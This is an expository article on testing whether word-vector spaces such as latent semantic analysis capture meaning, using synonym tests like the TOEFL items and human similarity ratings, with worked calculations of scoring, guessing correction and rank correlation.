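# Testing whether a word-vector space captures meaning by scoring it on an outside semantic task

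## Word vectors built from text and why they need an outside test

A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Programs derive these lists from a body of text, or corpus, by counting which words occur where, and the lists for a whole vocabulary make up a vector space (also called a semantic space). In a good space, words with related meanings are close together, so "car" is near "automobile" and far from "sonnet". Psychologists have used these spaces to model how people learn vocabulary, and designers of search systems have used them to find documents that share no words with the query. Both uses assume that the distances are related to meaning, but the calculations produce distances whether or not they are. Researchers therefore score a space on an external task, a test whose correct answers come from outside the corpus and the model, such as a vocabulary exam or a set of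 human similarity ratings.

### The distributional idea

All of these methods rely on the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. For example, "cat" and "dog" both fit a sentence about taking one's pet to the vet (Boleda 2026, *Distributional Semantics*). Two linguists of the 1950s usually get the credit for the hypothesis. The American Zellig Harris argued that difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution, and the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep*, reread both and found that their theories differ in many ways. Harris's theory covers only the internal workings of linguistic forms, while Firth's also covers the non-linguistic company that words keep. Programs that build vectors from text are closer to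 Harris, if only because linguistic forms are all that a corpus contains.

Under the distributional hypothesis, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. A program has to infer the reverse, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and this inference is not always safe. "Good" and "bad" both occur with "news", but they aren't synonyms. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) uses that pair to illustrate words with shared neighbours, and describes Harris's claim as strong on method and weak on semantics. The claim leaves open which facts about distribution to count, so whoever builds a space has to choose them. It also leaves open which differences in meaning those facts will track, and the builder has to find that out by experiment.

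### Latent semantic analysis, step by step

*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais, Furnas and colleagues, 1990) introduced latent semantic analysis (LSA) as a way of retrieving documents. LSA has five steps, each of which involves a choice.

The first step is to build a table with one row per word and one column per passage, where each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, used 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students to build a table of 60,768 words by 30,473 passages, averaging 151 words per passage. Each column represents its passage as a bag of words, which records which words occur and how often but not their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same column. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, concede that this is crude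 but add that search engines built on it work surprisingly well.

Next comes weighting. Landauer and Dumais replaced each count with

weightᵢⱼ = ln(1 + fᵢⱼ) / Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ and pᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ / Σⱼ fᵢⱼ.

Here fᵢⱼ is the count of word i in passage j. The logarithm damps repetition, so that a tenth occurrence in a passage adds much less than a second. Hᵢ is the word's entropy, a measure of how evenly its occurrences spread over the passages, and dividing by it shrinks words that turn up everywhere and so say little about any one passage. A word that occurs once in each of two passages has an entropy of ln 2, which gives its cells a weight of exactly 1. A word that occurs once in each of a thousand passages gets 0.10. (A word confined to a single passage would have an entropy of zero and break the formula, but the table includes only words that occur in at least two.)

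A second formula goes by the same name of log-entropy weighting. Dumais (1991), in *Improving the retrieval of information from external sources*, multiplies the logged count by one minus a normalised entropy:

weightᵢⱼ = ln(1 + fᵢⱼ) × (1 − Hᵢ / ln n), where n is the number of passages.

With 30,473 passages, the two words in the example above now get weights of 0.65 and 0.23. The widespread word's weight is about a third of the other's instead of a tenth, a large enough difference that anyone repeating an LSA study should check which version it used. Across Dumais's test collections, log-entropy weighting improved retrieval over raw counts by 40% on average.

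The third step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the weighted table X into a product of three matrices:

X = T₀ S₀ D₀′.

T₀ has a row for each word, and D₀ has a row for each passage. S₀ is zero except along its diagonal, which holds the singular values in decreasing order. Each singular value measures how much of the table one dimension accounts for. The product of the three matrices is exactly X.

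To truncate the decomposition, the analyst keeps the k largest singular values with their columns and discards the rest, which leaves X̂ = TSD′. No other table of rank k is closer to X in the least-squares sense. Landauer and Dumais kept about 300 dimensions in their most successful runs, so each word became about 300 numbers instead of 30,473.

Last, the program compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

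cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² × √Σᵢ vᵢ²).

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. Landauer and Dumais prefer the cosine on practical grounds, because it usually worked best in retrieval.

### Nine titles in two dimensions

*An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) works through a table small enough to check by hand, which Deerwester and colleagues had used earlier. The passages are the titles of nine technical memos. Five are about human-computer interaction (c1 to c5), such as "The EPS user interface management system", and four are about graph theory (m1 to m4), such as "Graph minors: A survey". The rows are the twelve content words that occur in at least two titles. The example leaves out the weighting.

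"Human" occurs in titles c1 and c4, "user" in c2, c3 and c5, and "minors" in m3 and m4, so "human" shares no title with either of the other two words. The correlation between rows of raw counts is −.38 for "human" and "user" and −.29 for "human" and "minors". (The paper labels the coefficient Spearman's, but Pearson's formula yields its later figures.) By this measure, "human" is slightly closer to "minors", a term from graph theory, than to "user". When two words share no title and neither occurs twice in a title, their correlation depends only on how many titles each occurs in, regardless of meaning. "User" occurs in three titles and "minors" in two, so "user" has the lower correlation with "human".

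Now keep two dimensions, with singular values 3.34 and 2.54, and multiply the matrices back together. Every cell changes. The word "trees" does not occur in m4, but its values on the two dimensions are .01 and .49 and the title's are .08 and .53, so the new entry is

.01 × 3.34 × .08 + .49 × 2.54 × .53 = .66.

The entry for "survey", which occurs in m4, drops from 1 to .42. Landauer and colleagues interpret such entries as estimates of how often a word would appear across many similar titles.

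In the rebuilt table, the correlation between "human" and "user" is .94, and between "human" and "minors" it is −.83. The cosines for both pairs start at 0 and become about .89 and −.27 in two dimensions. These changes come from the other words that each term shares titles with. "Human" and "user" both share titles with "interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS", whereas "minors" occurs with "graph", "trees" and "survey". The average correlation among the five titles on human-computer interaction rises from .02 to .92, and the average between the two topics falls from −.30 to −.72. Retrieval also improves. For the query "human computer interaction", word matching returns c1, c2 and c4, but Deerwester and colleagues found that all five titles on the topic lay near the query in the two-dimensional space, including c3 and c5, which contain none of its words.

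### Why the factorisation cannot say which k is right

It is easy to look at .94 and approve. But a reader approves because a reader already knows that humans and users belong together, and that the memos have two topics. Without that knowledge, what recommends two dimensions over one or three? The factors that Landauer and colleagues print are enough to rebuild the table at other values of k:

| Dimensions kept (k) | Share of the table's sum of squares reproduced | "human" with "user" | "human" with "minors" |
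|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 57% | .94 | −.83 |
| 3 | 75% | about −.05 | about −.5 |
| 9 (all) | 100% | −.38 | −.29 |

With one dimension, every word correlates perfectly with every other. With three, the well-known link between "human" and "user" disappears. The share of the data reproduced rises steadily as dimensions are added, with no visible change at two. An analyst who went by variance would probably have kept three dimensions, because the third singular value (2.35) is nearly as large as the second, while the fourth is much smaller (1.64). The example works so well with two because Deerwester and colleagues, as they say themselves, picked titles and words for which two dimensions would be enough.

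Most uses of factor analysis aim to describe the data compactly, so variance is a sensible guide to choosing k, the number of dimensions. LSA aims to recover the structure behind the word counts, which Deerwester and colleagues regard as unreliable evidence. An author who wrote "access" might as easily have written "retrieval", so the absence of the second word from a document is an accident. A space that reproduced the table of counts perfectly would reproduce these accidents too. Deerwester and colleagues therefore want k large enough to hold the real structure and small enough to leave out the noise, but they call the proper way to choose it an open issue.

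Landauer and Dumais use a story to explain why the right number of dimensions should help. Jack estimates the distances between three houses from a hill and phones them to Jill: A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and B is 8 from C. Jill can draw these distances as a triangle. Then Jack mentions that the houses all stand on one straight road. On a line, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so Jill corrects the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the dimensionality has improved every estimate. If the road had been curved, forcing the houses onto a line would have made the estimates worse. Jill needed Jack to tell her that the road was straight, because she could not have worked it out from three distances that fit a triangle.

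Nobody can directly observe how many dimensions a word space should have. Landauer and colleagues conclude that the customary choice by variance "is not appropriate" and that LSA needs "some external criterion of validity" instead. They suggest performance on a synonym test, or success at predicting words deleted from passages before the analysis. Predicting deleted words checks the space against more text, so it bears on meaning only if the distributional hypothesis is already true, whereas a synonym test checks the space against answers that people wrote. Early practice was pragmatic. Deerwester and colleagues kept the number of dimensions, k, that gave good retrieval, and Dumais reports choosing it "simply by what works best". This can inflate a score when the same test is used both to choose k and to report the result.

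### Counting words against words

One might hope to escape the problem by skipping the factorisation. Many spaces do without it. They count words against words instead of words against passages: a window slides along the text, and the program records how often each context word falls within, say, two words of each target word. (Turney and Pantel treat both as tables of words by contexts, with LSA's passages as one kind of context.) Raw counts of this sort favour common words such as "the", so the usual weighting compares each count with what chance would produce. For a target word t and a context word c, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

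PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ].

*The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models* (2016) expresses pointwise mutual information in raw counts as the logarithm of f(t, c) × N / (f(t) × f(c)), where f(t, c) is the number of times the words t and c occur together, f(t) and f(c) are their separate counts, and N is the number of words in the corpus. Suppose that t occurs 1,000 times and c 500 times in a million words. We would then expect them to occur together 0.5 times by chance. If they actually occur together ten times, the ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.0.

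Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) keeps such values and sets the negative ones to zero:

PPMI(t, c) = max(0, PMI(t, c)).

Bullinaria and Levy (2007), in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics*, point out that two words can co-occur less often than chance predicts for many reasons, including poor coverage of the words in the corpus, so a negative value is weak evidence about meaning.

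PPMI vectors involve no k, but they do involve a window, and its size changes which words count as neighbours. Sahlgren built two spaces from the same ten million words of English texts at high-school level. The first counted words by sections of about 150 words, and the neighbours of "knife" included "cut", "blade" and "spoon", as well as "noni" and "nimuk", the names of a boy and his dog in a text where a knife matters to the plot. The second counted words within two places on either side, and the neighbours included "hammer", "shovel", "pencil", "hat" and, again, "spoon". Passage counts bring together words that turn up in the same stretch of text (a syntagmatic relation), while small windows bring together words that could replace one another in a sentence (a paradigmatic relation). The contrast is not absolute, because truncation lets LSA relate words that never share a passage, such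 as "human" and "user". The corpus alone gives no basis for deciding which list better captures the meaning of "knife", because both lists correctly describe how the word is used in it.

### Reliable vectors and valid ones

Bullinaria and Levy ask two questions about the quality of a vector space. The first is how statistically reliable the vectors are, meaning how similar they would be if they were built from a different sample of text. This can be tested with the corpus alone. The second is how well the vectors do what one expects of a semantic representation, which has to be tested against something external, such as human performance on a suitable task.

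For the first test, they split the British National Corpus, a collection of texts from varied sources, into two halves of 44.8 million words each. They built PPMI vectors from each half, using a window of one word on either side. For about 200 words, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the word's vector from one half and its vector from the other. They compared this with the word's distance to a related word, such as "sister" for "brother", and to an unrelated control word. As hoped, a word's two vectors were generally closest to each other, with the related word further away and the control furthest. The more often a word occurred, the closer its two vectors were.

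They repeated the exercise with two samples of 4.6 million words, the size of Landauer and Dumais's encyclopedia text. The pattern was still there but weaker, and the vectors were worse for rare words. This kind of test catches real faults. "Noni" would be unlikely to remain a neighbour of "knife", since the story would probably appear in only one half.

This check cannot detect a space that consistently records something other than meaning. If the vectors recorded only spelling, the two halves would agree perfectly, and "car" would lie next to "cat". The check is still worth running first, because poor reliability limits how well a space can do on any test of meaning, but a perfect result doesn't show that the space captures meaning. Even in Bullinaria and Levy's comparison, only the distance between a word and its double is purely internal. Someone had to use their knowledge of English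 to decide that "brother" and "sister" are related.

Inspecting individual word pairs also can't establish whether a space captures meaning. In an encyclopedia space that Landauer and colleagues inspected, "physician", "patient" and "bedside" had cosines above .5, which looks right, but "verbally" and "sadomasochism" had a cosine of .8. Pairs of synonyms from a dictionary averaged about .18, as did pairs of antonyms, while unrelated words from the same source averaged less than a twelfth of that. The synonym average is encouraging, but a single cosine, even a high one, may mean nothing. Landauer and colleagues warn that these similarities should match human ones only in averages over many pairs and many people. A test therefore needs many items and an answer key fixed in advance.

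The most familiar of these tests is the multiple-choice synonym test, on which LSA in 1997 roughly equalled the average score of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. Others compare the cosines between word vectors with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, or check whether words fall nearest the centre of their own category. Bullinaria and Levy used 53 categories, such as metals, fruits and sports, with ten words in each. Analogy questions test relations between pairs of words. Priming experiments supply reaction times to compare with the vectors, since people recognise a word faster just after a related one. Tests of whole passages may use a judge's decisions about which documents answer a query, teachers' marks on essays, or the answer key to a multiple-choice exam in a school subject. Researchers can run the same tests on vectors from neural language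 models, whose lowest layer Boleda likens to a distributional space.

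## Giving a vector space a synonym test

A synonym item gives a word, called the stem, and several alternatives, one of which is closest to the stem in meaning. Language examiners use such items to measure vocabulary. A program can answer them from a vector space by computing the cosine between the stem's vector and each alternative's vector, then choosing the alternative with the highest cosine. In 1997 Landauer and Dumais tried this with 80 retired items from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The Educational Testing Service supplied the items, along with data on how people had answered them. Many researchers have used the same 80 items since, so quirks in the items can affect many studies' results.

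### Getting hold of the items

The TOEFL items are under copyright. Researchers can get them by writing to the University of Colorado, according to the ACL wiki page *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, which collects scores on the test. Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2023) obtained them this way, for research use only, for *Establishing Vocabulary Tests as a Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Bullinaria and Levy's web page *Corpus Derived Semantic Representations*, updated in May 2026, also lists the test's 400 words (80 stems and 320 alternatives) among the word sets they share.

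The restriction can also make results harder to compare. Levy, Bullinaria and McCormick (2017), in *Semantic vector evaluation and human performance on a new vocabulary MCQ test*, point out that researchers who can't publish the items also can't clearly report small changes to them, such as replacing a word that the corpus lacks. Two papers may then give scores on slightly different tests without readers being able to tell. They also object that the test has only eighty items, and that these may differ in difficulty and in the relation they test, with some asking for a near-synonym and others for something looser, such as a member of the same category.

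Their remedy was a free test of 200 items. Each stem and its correct answer are nouns that share an entry in WordNet, a hand-made database of synonym sets. Half the stems are common and half are rare. For each item, they drew three wrong alternatives at random from the remaining nouns, keeping their average length and frequency close to those of the correct word so that neither would reveal the answer.

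Wrong options drawn at random can include a real synonym. For the stem "benefit", the answer from WordNet is "welfare", and the randomly drawn options were "flask", "lipstick" and "advantage". Plenty of English speakers would call "advantage" the better synonym, and people's accuracy on this item was below chance. Someone has to read through the items before using them.

Some vocabulary tests suit word vectors badly or not at all. *Mining the Web for Synonyms* (Turney, 2001) used 50 items written for students of English as a second language, in which the stem appears in a sentence. In one, farmers "tap" maple syrup from their trees, and the alternatives are "drain", "boil", "knock" and "rap". Without the sentence, "knock" and "rap" look like better answers than "drain". A space with one vector per word can't use the sentence, so a wrong answer here is weak evidence of the quality of the vectors.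 Martínez and colleagues also used StuVoc, a test for university students in which some of the alternatives are short descriptions. Using these would require a rule for turning several words into one vector, and the score would then depend on that rule as well.

### Checking that every word has a vector

Before computing anything, the researcher has to check that the test words occur in the training text. Landauer and Dumais treated every distinct spelling as a separate word, so occurrences of "levy" did not count towards "levied". For six of the 80 items, their encyclopedia text lacked the stem, the correct alternative or both. They scored each of these items .25, the average score for guessing blindly among four alternatives.

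Their total was 51.5, so the cosines must have picked the right word in 50 of the other 74 items. The same 50 answers can produce three different percentages:

| Treatment of the six items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Give each .25 | 51.5 / 80 | 64.4% |
| Leave them out | 50 / 74 | 67.6% |

The first and last scores differ by five percentage points, although the vectors are the same. Giving .25 seems the fairest of the three, since a student who has never seen a word can still guess. Leaving the items out is likely to inflate the score, because words missing from a corpus tend to be rare, and items with rare words are usually hard.

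The .25 rule does not cover an item in which only a wrong alternative is missing. A program can still compare the other three cosines, but a blind guess would succeed one time in three, so the item is easier than the rest. It is best to report the number of such items.

Another option is to replace the missing words. Levy and colleagues did this when they gave their new test to some ready-made sets of vectors. One set lacked 17 of the 1,000 words because of their British spelling, so they used the vectors for the American spellings, which hardly changes the test. Another set lacked seven words, and they substituted related words, which does alter the questions. This could affect up to seven of the 200 items, or 3.5 percentage points. The two sets scored 87.0% and 86.5%, so the substitutions could have decided which scored higher.

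### One item, worked through

The item that researchers usually print as an example has the stem "levied". Turney reproduces the cosines for it from an LSA space built on the encyclopedia:

| Alternative | Cosine with "levied" |
|---|---|
| imposed | 0.70 |
| believed | 0.09 |
| requested | 0.05 |
| correlated | −0.03 |

"Imposed" has the highest cosine and is the correct answer, so the item scores 1. The score depends only on which choice has the highest cosine. If the cosine for "imposed" had been 0.10, the item would still have scored 1, and at 0.08 it would have scored 0.

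### The 1997 result and the correction for guessing

Landauer and Dumais tested the encyclopedia space described earlier on all 80 items. As passages, they had used the first 2,000 characters of each article, or the whole article if it was shorter, because the file had no consistent paragraph marks. They admit this was crude. Some "passages" were only cross-references, such as "Constantinople: See Istanbul", and others continued across a change of topic.

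With about 300 dimensions, LSA scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. A large sample of applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges had taken tests containing these items, and they averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. Landauer and Dumais had heard that an average score was good enough for admission to many universities.

A test-taker who knew nothing would still get about 20 of the 80 items right, so they also corrected both scores for guessing. The usual correction assumes that a person knows some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. If a person knows K items out of N, and each item has four alternatives, the expected number of right answers is K + (N − K)/4. Solving this for K/N gives

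corrected score = (correct − chance) / (1 − chance),

where "correct" is the proportion of right answers and "chance" is the proportion that blind guessing would achieve. For LSA this is

(.644 − .25) / (1 − .25) = .525.

LSA's score of 51.5 is equivalent to 42 known answers plus 9.5 correct guesses, a quarter of the remaining 38. The same correction lowers the applicants' score from 64.5% to 52.7%. Subtracting a third of a point for every wrong answer gives the same results. For LSA, 51.5 minus a third of 28.5 is 42.

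The story behind the formula doesn't fit a vector space very well. A program that takes the highest cosine never guesses, except on items with missing words, and its wrong answers come from vectors that are partly right or actively misleading. So it would be a mistake to conclude that 42 of the stems had good vectors and 38 had useless ones. The correction is better understood as a change of scale, which puts blind guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%. (A score below chance comes out negative.)

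Papers mix the two scales. Landauer and Dumais give both figures for their main result but only corrected ones when they vary the number of dimensions. ACL lists LSA at 64.38%, with a note explaining why the original paper also contains the figure 52.5%. Two scores are comparable only if both are corrected or both are uncorrected. Without dimension reduction, the corrected score was 16%, and a reader who compared this with the uncorrected 64.4% would wrongly conclude that dimension reduction had quadrupled the score.

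### How the score depends on the number of dimensions

To settle how many dimensions to keep, Landauer and Dumais used the TOEFL items as their outside test. They repeated the test with as few as two dimensions and as many as about 1,050, which was the limit of their computing power. They could also test the full table, since that needs no factorisation. Their results in corrected scores, with the equivalents in raw scores, were roughly these:

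| Dimensions kept | Corrected score | Raw score | Items out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% | 35% | 28 |
| A broad region around 300 | 45–53% | 59–64% | 47–51.5 |
| 30,473 (no reduction) | 16% | 37% | 29.5 |

Earlier psychological studies of word meaning typically used two or three dimensions, which did barely better than guessing on this test. Keeping all the dimensions was not much better. Landauer and Dumais conclude that using the right number of dimensions roughly tripled the number of words learned. The tripling applies only to the scores corrected for guessing, which rose from 15.8% to 52.5%, but raw scores also rose substantially, from 29.5 items to 51.5. Landauer and colleagues report that simply choosing the alternative that shares the most passages with the stem gives a corrected score of 11%.

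The curve has a dip near the top, at 200 dimensions, that Landauer and Dumais could not explain. They note, though, that a very small change in a cosine can sometimes change which alternative is chosen. Each item that switches between right and wrong moves the corrected score by 1.7 percentage points.

Trying many values can produce a peak by chance, so Landauer and Dumais checked this one by fitting one logarithmic curve to the points below 300 dimensions and another to the points above. They left out the point at 300, because they had picked it for its height, and the full table, because it was far from the other points. Scores rose below 300 with a correlation of .98 and fell above it with a correlation of −.86, both with p-values under .0002. Those p-values are probably too small, because the calculation assumes the points are independent, but every point comes from the same 80 items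 and neighbouring spaces share most of their dimensions. Still, correlations this strong leave little doubt that the score rises and then falls.

The best number of dimensions may not be exactly 300. In a footnote, Landauer and Dumais concede that searching for the best number "takes some advantage of chance". But they argue that no number should be much better than any other unless something like their proposed mechanism is at work, and they say they fitted none of the model's other settings to the test.

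The reply is a good one for the size of the effect, because luck would not raise the score from 29.5 right answers to 51.5. But luck could easily account for the last few, and the famous match with the applicants depends on those. Elsewhere in the same broad region, the score was as low as 47 items, more than four below the human average.

### A finer measure than right or wrong

Counting right answers discards a lot of information. An item in which the correct alternative is ahead by .001 counts the same as "levied", and an item in which it is behind by .001 counts for nothing. For some of their later work, Landauer and Dumais therefore used a discrimination ratio:

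z = (cosine of stem and correct alternative − mean cosine of stem and wrong alternatives) / standard deviation of the cosines of stem and wrong alternatives.

For "levied", the wrong alternatives have a mean cosine of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.061, so the ratio is (0.70 − 0.037) / 0.061, or about 10.9. This standard deviation uses the sample formula, which divides by n − 1. Dividing by n instead raises the ratio to 13.3, so anyone who uses the measure should specify which formula they used.

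Landauer and Dumais report a value of 0.89 for the test at 300 dimensions, so "levied" is an exceptionally easy item. It also shows a weakness of the ratio, which relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three numbers. If the wrong alternatives happen to have almost equal cosines, the ratio can become enormous.

The ratio has the advantage of showing changes too small to alter many answers. To test whether passage length mattered, Landauer and Dumais cut their text into pieces of at most 500 characters. This gave 68,527 passages averaging 73 words, about half the original length. The ratio went from 0.89 to 0.93, which they regard as virtually no change.

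### Replacing words with nonsense

Landauer and Dumais also used the finer measure to study how a word's vector improves as the corpus grows. They wanted to explain why children learn more words than reading tests can account for. By their estimate, American schoolchildren in the late elementary years learn 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly from reading, and read about 50 paragraphs a day. Yet when researchers test children on the words in a passage before and after they read it, only about one word per 20 paragraphs goes from wrong to right. At that rate a child would learn 2.5 words a day. Landauer and Dumais suspected that reading a paragraph also improves a child's knowledge of words that are not in it, which these tests would miss.

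In LSA this can certainly happen, because every word's vector depends on the whole table. To measure how much it happens, they had to vary two things separately: the number of passages containing a word, and the amount of other text. They did the first by substitution. For each TOEFL stem, they picked some of the passages in which it occurred and replaced it there with a nonsense word. They then built the space and put the nonsense word in the stem's place in the test. The nonsense word had natural contexts, taken from a real word, but they could decide how many. On average it occurred in 2.0, 3.8, 7.4, 12.8 or 22.2 passages. (They had aimed for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but some stems were too rare.)

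For the second, they reduced the corpus in steps from 30,473 passages to 2,500 by removing passages that contained no words from the test. They kept the vectors of the alternatives at the quality the full corpus gave them, so that any change in the ratio came from the stem.

Both factors raised the ratio, and each helped more when there was more of the other. One equation fitted the results closely, with a correlation of .98 between its predictions and the observed ratios:

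z = 0.128 × log₁₀(0.076 T) × log₁₀(31.91 S),

where T is the total number of passages and S is the number containing the stem. At the extremes of the experiment, the equation gives these values:

| | 2,500 passages in all | 30,473 passages in all |
|---|---|---|
| Stem in 2 passages | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Stem in 22.2 passages | 0.83 | 1.23 |

In the top row, the stem occurs in the same two passages throughout, but its ratio still rises by almost half, only because the program has more text about other things. A test word that occurs only twice in the corpus will pass the vocabulary check, but its vector will be much worse than that of a word that occurs 20 times, so it is worth reporting how often each test word occurs as well as whether it occurs.

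### Where "three quarters" comes from

Landauer and Dumais then used the equation to estimate how much a seventh grader would learn from reading one more passage. They assumed the child had already read 3.8 million words, equivalent to 25,000 of their passages, and took each word's frequency from a large sample of school texts. For every word in the language, they calculated how much the next passage would raise the child's chance of answering a TOEFL-style question on that word correctly, both if the passage contained the word and if it did not.

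The direct effect was 0.0007 words gained per word read, or about 0.05 for a 70-word paragraph. The indirect effect on any single absent word is only a few millionths, but it applies to all the other words in the language and adds up to 0.15. The total is 0.20 words per paragraph, or 10 words a day for 50 paragraphs, which is about what children achieve. Because the indirect effect accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20, Landauer and Dumais conclude that about three quarters of LSA's word knowledge is indirect. They are more certain that LSA learns a great deal about similarity of meaning from text, and less certain that the language people encounter contains enough information for them to learn what vocabulary tests measure.

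The three-quarters figure is less firm than it sounds. It describes the gain from one passage at one point in the child's reading, and isn't really a measure of everything LSA has learned. Landauer and Dumais say that such estimates are meaningful only for a particular combination of S and T.

The estimate also depends on treating an encyclopedia passage, which averages 151 words, as equivalent to a child's paragraph of 70 words. The paper defends this on the grounds that shorter passages made almost no difference to the ratio. But counting the direct effect for all 151 words doubles it to about 0.11 and lowers the indirect share to roughly three fifths.

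Finally, they converted the ratios into chances of a right answer. They assumed that the wrong cosines follow a normal distribution and counted an answer as right if the correct cosine exceeded the expected highest of three wrong ones. For the ratio of 0.89, this predicts 52% right answers. The conversion is supposed to give the proportion of right answers before any correction, which was 64.4%, so the prediction is too low, although it is close to the corrected score of 52.5%. The predictions do rise and fall with the observed scores (the correlation is .89), so the method may be good enough for a rough estimate.

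The experiment with nonsense words doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It shows directly that text that doesn't contain a word can improve that word's vector.

### Comparing the mistakes with people's

Two test-takers can get the same score while choosing different answers, so Landauer and Dumais also checked whether LSA's cosines matched the applicants' choices. For each item, which more than 1,000 applicants had answered, they correlated the cosines of the alternatives with the proportions of applicants who chose them. Landauer and colleagues report an average correlation of .70 over the 80 items.

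That figure partly repeats what the score already showed, because the correct alternative usually has the highest cosine and is usually the most popular with students, which alone produces a positive correlation. Leaving out the correct alternatives gives a fairer comparison, and the average then falls to .44. So the wrong words that tempted students also tended to be closer to the stem in the space. With only three wrong alternatives per item, a single correlation means almost nothing, so only the average counts as evidence. Landauer and colleagues observe that one person's choices would not correlate perfectly with a group's either, but judging how close LSA's .44 comes to that level would require a figure for individual students.

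Some of LSA's mistakes were unlike people's. It rated "nurse" closer to "physician" (cosine .47) than "doctor" (.41), a mistake few of the applicants would have made. Landauer and colleagues suggest that LSA is sometimes more sensitive to the contexts that words share than to the features that distinguish their meanings. Physicians and nurses appear in the same passages about hospitals and patients, so counting words by passage gives little evidence that they are different jobs.

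When people and vectors make the same mistake, the item itself may be flawed. On the new test by Levy and colleagues, two of the three best human participants and four of the five sets of vectors got the "benefit" item wrong. A few items like that could produce a high correlation between human and machine errors, so it makes sense to examine the shared errors before treating them as a sign that a model works the way people do.

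Levy and colleagues also found that students did much worse when the stem was a rare word, but none of the five sets of vectors did noticeably worse. The 85 students who spoke only English averaged 79% (86% on common stems and 72% on rare ones), and the 77 who also spoke other languages averaged 71% (81% and 61%). The vectors scored between 86.5% and 92% overall, and three of the sets did better on rare stems.

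The likely reason is the size of the corpora, the smallest of which had two billion words. Even the rarest stem occurred 98 times in that corpus, so the program had plenty of evidence about words that many students had hardly ever met. Landauer and Dumais's model used a corpus closer in size to what a child reads. Levy and colleagues think it may therefore have been the better psychological model, despite its lower score.

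Later programs have made far fewer mistakes on the original 80 items, and some word-vector methods had nearly perfect scores by the early 2010s. In October 2023, Martínez and colleagues gave the items to seven language models as written questions. The models answered in words, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores from cosines. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B each scored 98.8%, or one mistake, and Meta's Llama-7B scored 76.3%.

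The models missed different items, which suggests that the errors didn't come from just one or two faulty questions. But three models, including GPT-4, made the same mistake on "fashion", choosing "rage" instead of "manner". The error is easy to understand, since a fashion can be all the rage. The correct answer depended on the other sense of the word, as in "in a similar fashion", and the item included no sentence to show which sense was meant.

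## Comparing a vector space with human similarity ratings

A synonym item tests only which alternative is closest in meaning to the stem, whereas similarity ratings test the whole range of closeness. People rate pairs of words on a scale from nothing in common to the same meaning, and the researcher averages the ratings for each pair. The researcher then computes the cosine between the two words' vectors for each pair. The vector space's score is the correlation between these cosines and the average ratings.

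### From two lists to one score

A cosine of .6 does not correspond to any particular rating, so researchers usually ignore the values and compare the order of the pairs. They do this with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank the pairs from 1 (the closest) to n, once by rating and once by cosine, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of pair i. If no pairs tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

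Here is the calculation for five pairs with invented ratings and cosines:

| Pair | Rating (0–10) | Rank | Cosine | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, couch | 9.4 | 1 | .74 | 2 | 1 |
| violin, cello | 7.1 | 2 | .69 | 3 | 1 |
| bread, butter | 2.8 | 3 | .81 | 1 | 4 |
| lamp, spoon | 1.9 | 4 | .22 | 4 | 0 |
| cloud, verb | 0.3 | 5 | .05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = .70. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If pairs tie, each gets the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks.

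Some papers instead report the Pearson correlation of the raw values, which can differ greatly from the Spearman correlation. Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims (2013), in *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures*, tested ten measures of relatedness, most of them based on WordNet. On one set of 30 noun pairs, one measure had a Pearson correlation of .36 with the human ratings and a Spearman correlation of .80, because its scores ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as the ratings but were spaced differently.

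The score depends on what the researcher asked the raters. In the invented example, the only pair out of order is "bread" and "butter". These words often occur together but name different foods, so people who judge similarity give them a low rating. If the same people had judged how related the words are, they might have ranked this pair second, and ρ would have been .90 with the same vectors.

### How the main datasets came about

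In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough published *Contextual correlates of synonymy*, which tested the distributional hypothesis 25 years before LSA. They asked 51 people to sort 65 slips of paper, each with a pair of nouns on it, by "similarity of meaning" and then score each pair from 0 to 4. Nouns with more similar meanings shared more of the words around them, but this overlap was reliable only for identifying very similar pairs.

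Zesch and Gurevych (2006), in *Automatically creating datasets for measures of semantic relatedness*, point out that sorting slips becomes cumbersome with several hundred pairs. Later datasets use other procedures. Gabrilovich (2002) explains in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* that 13 people rated 153 pairs and 16 people rated another 200, all on a scale from 0 to 10. WordSim-353 simply combines the two sets. The instructions asked for a "similarity score" but defined 10 as "VERY closely related" and told raters to count antonyms as similar.

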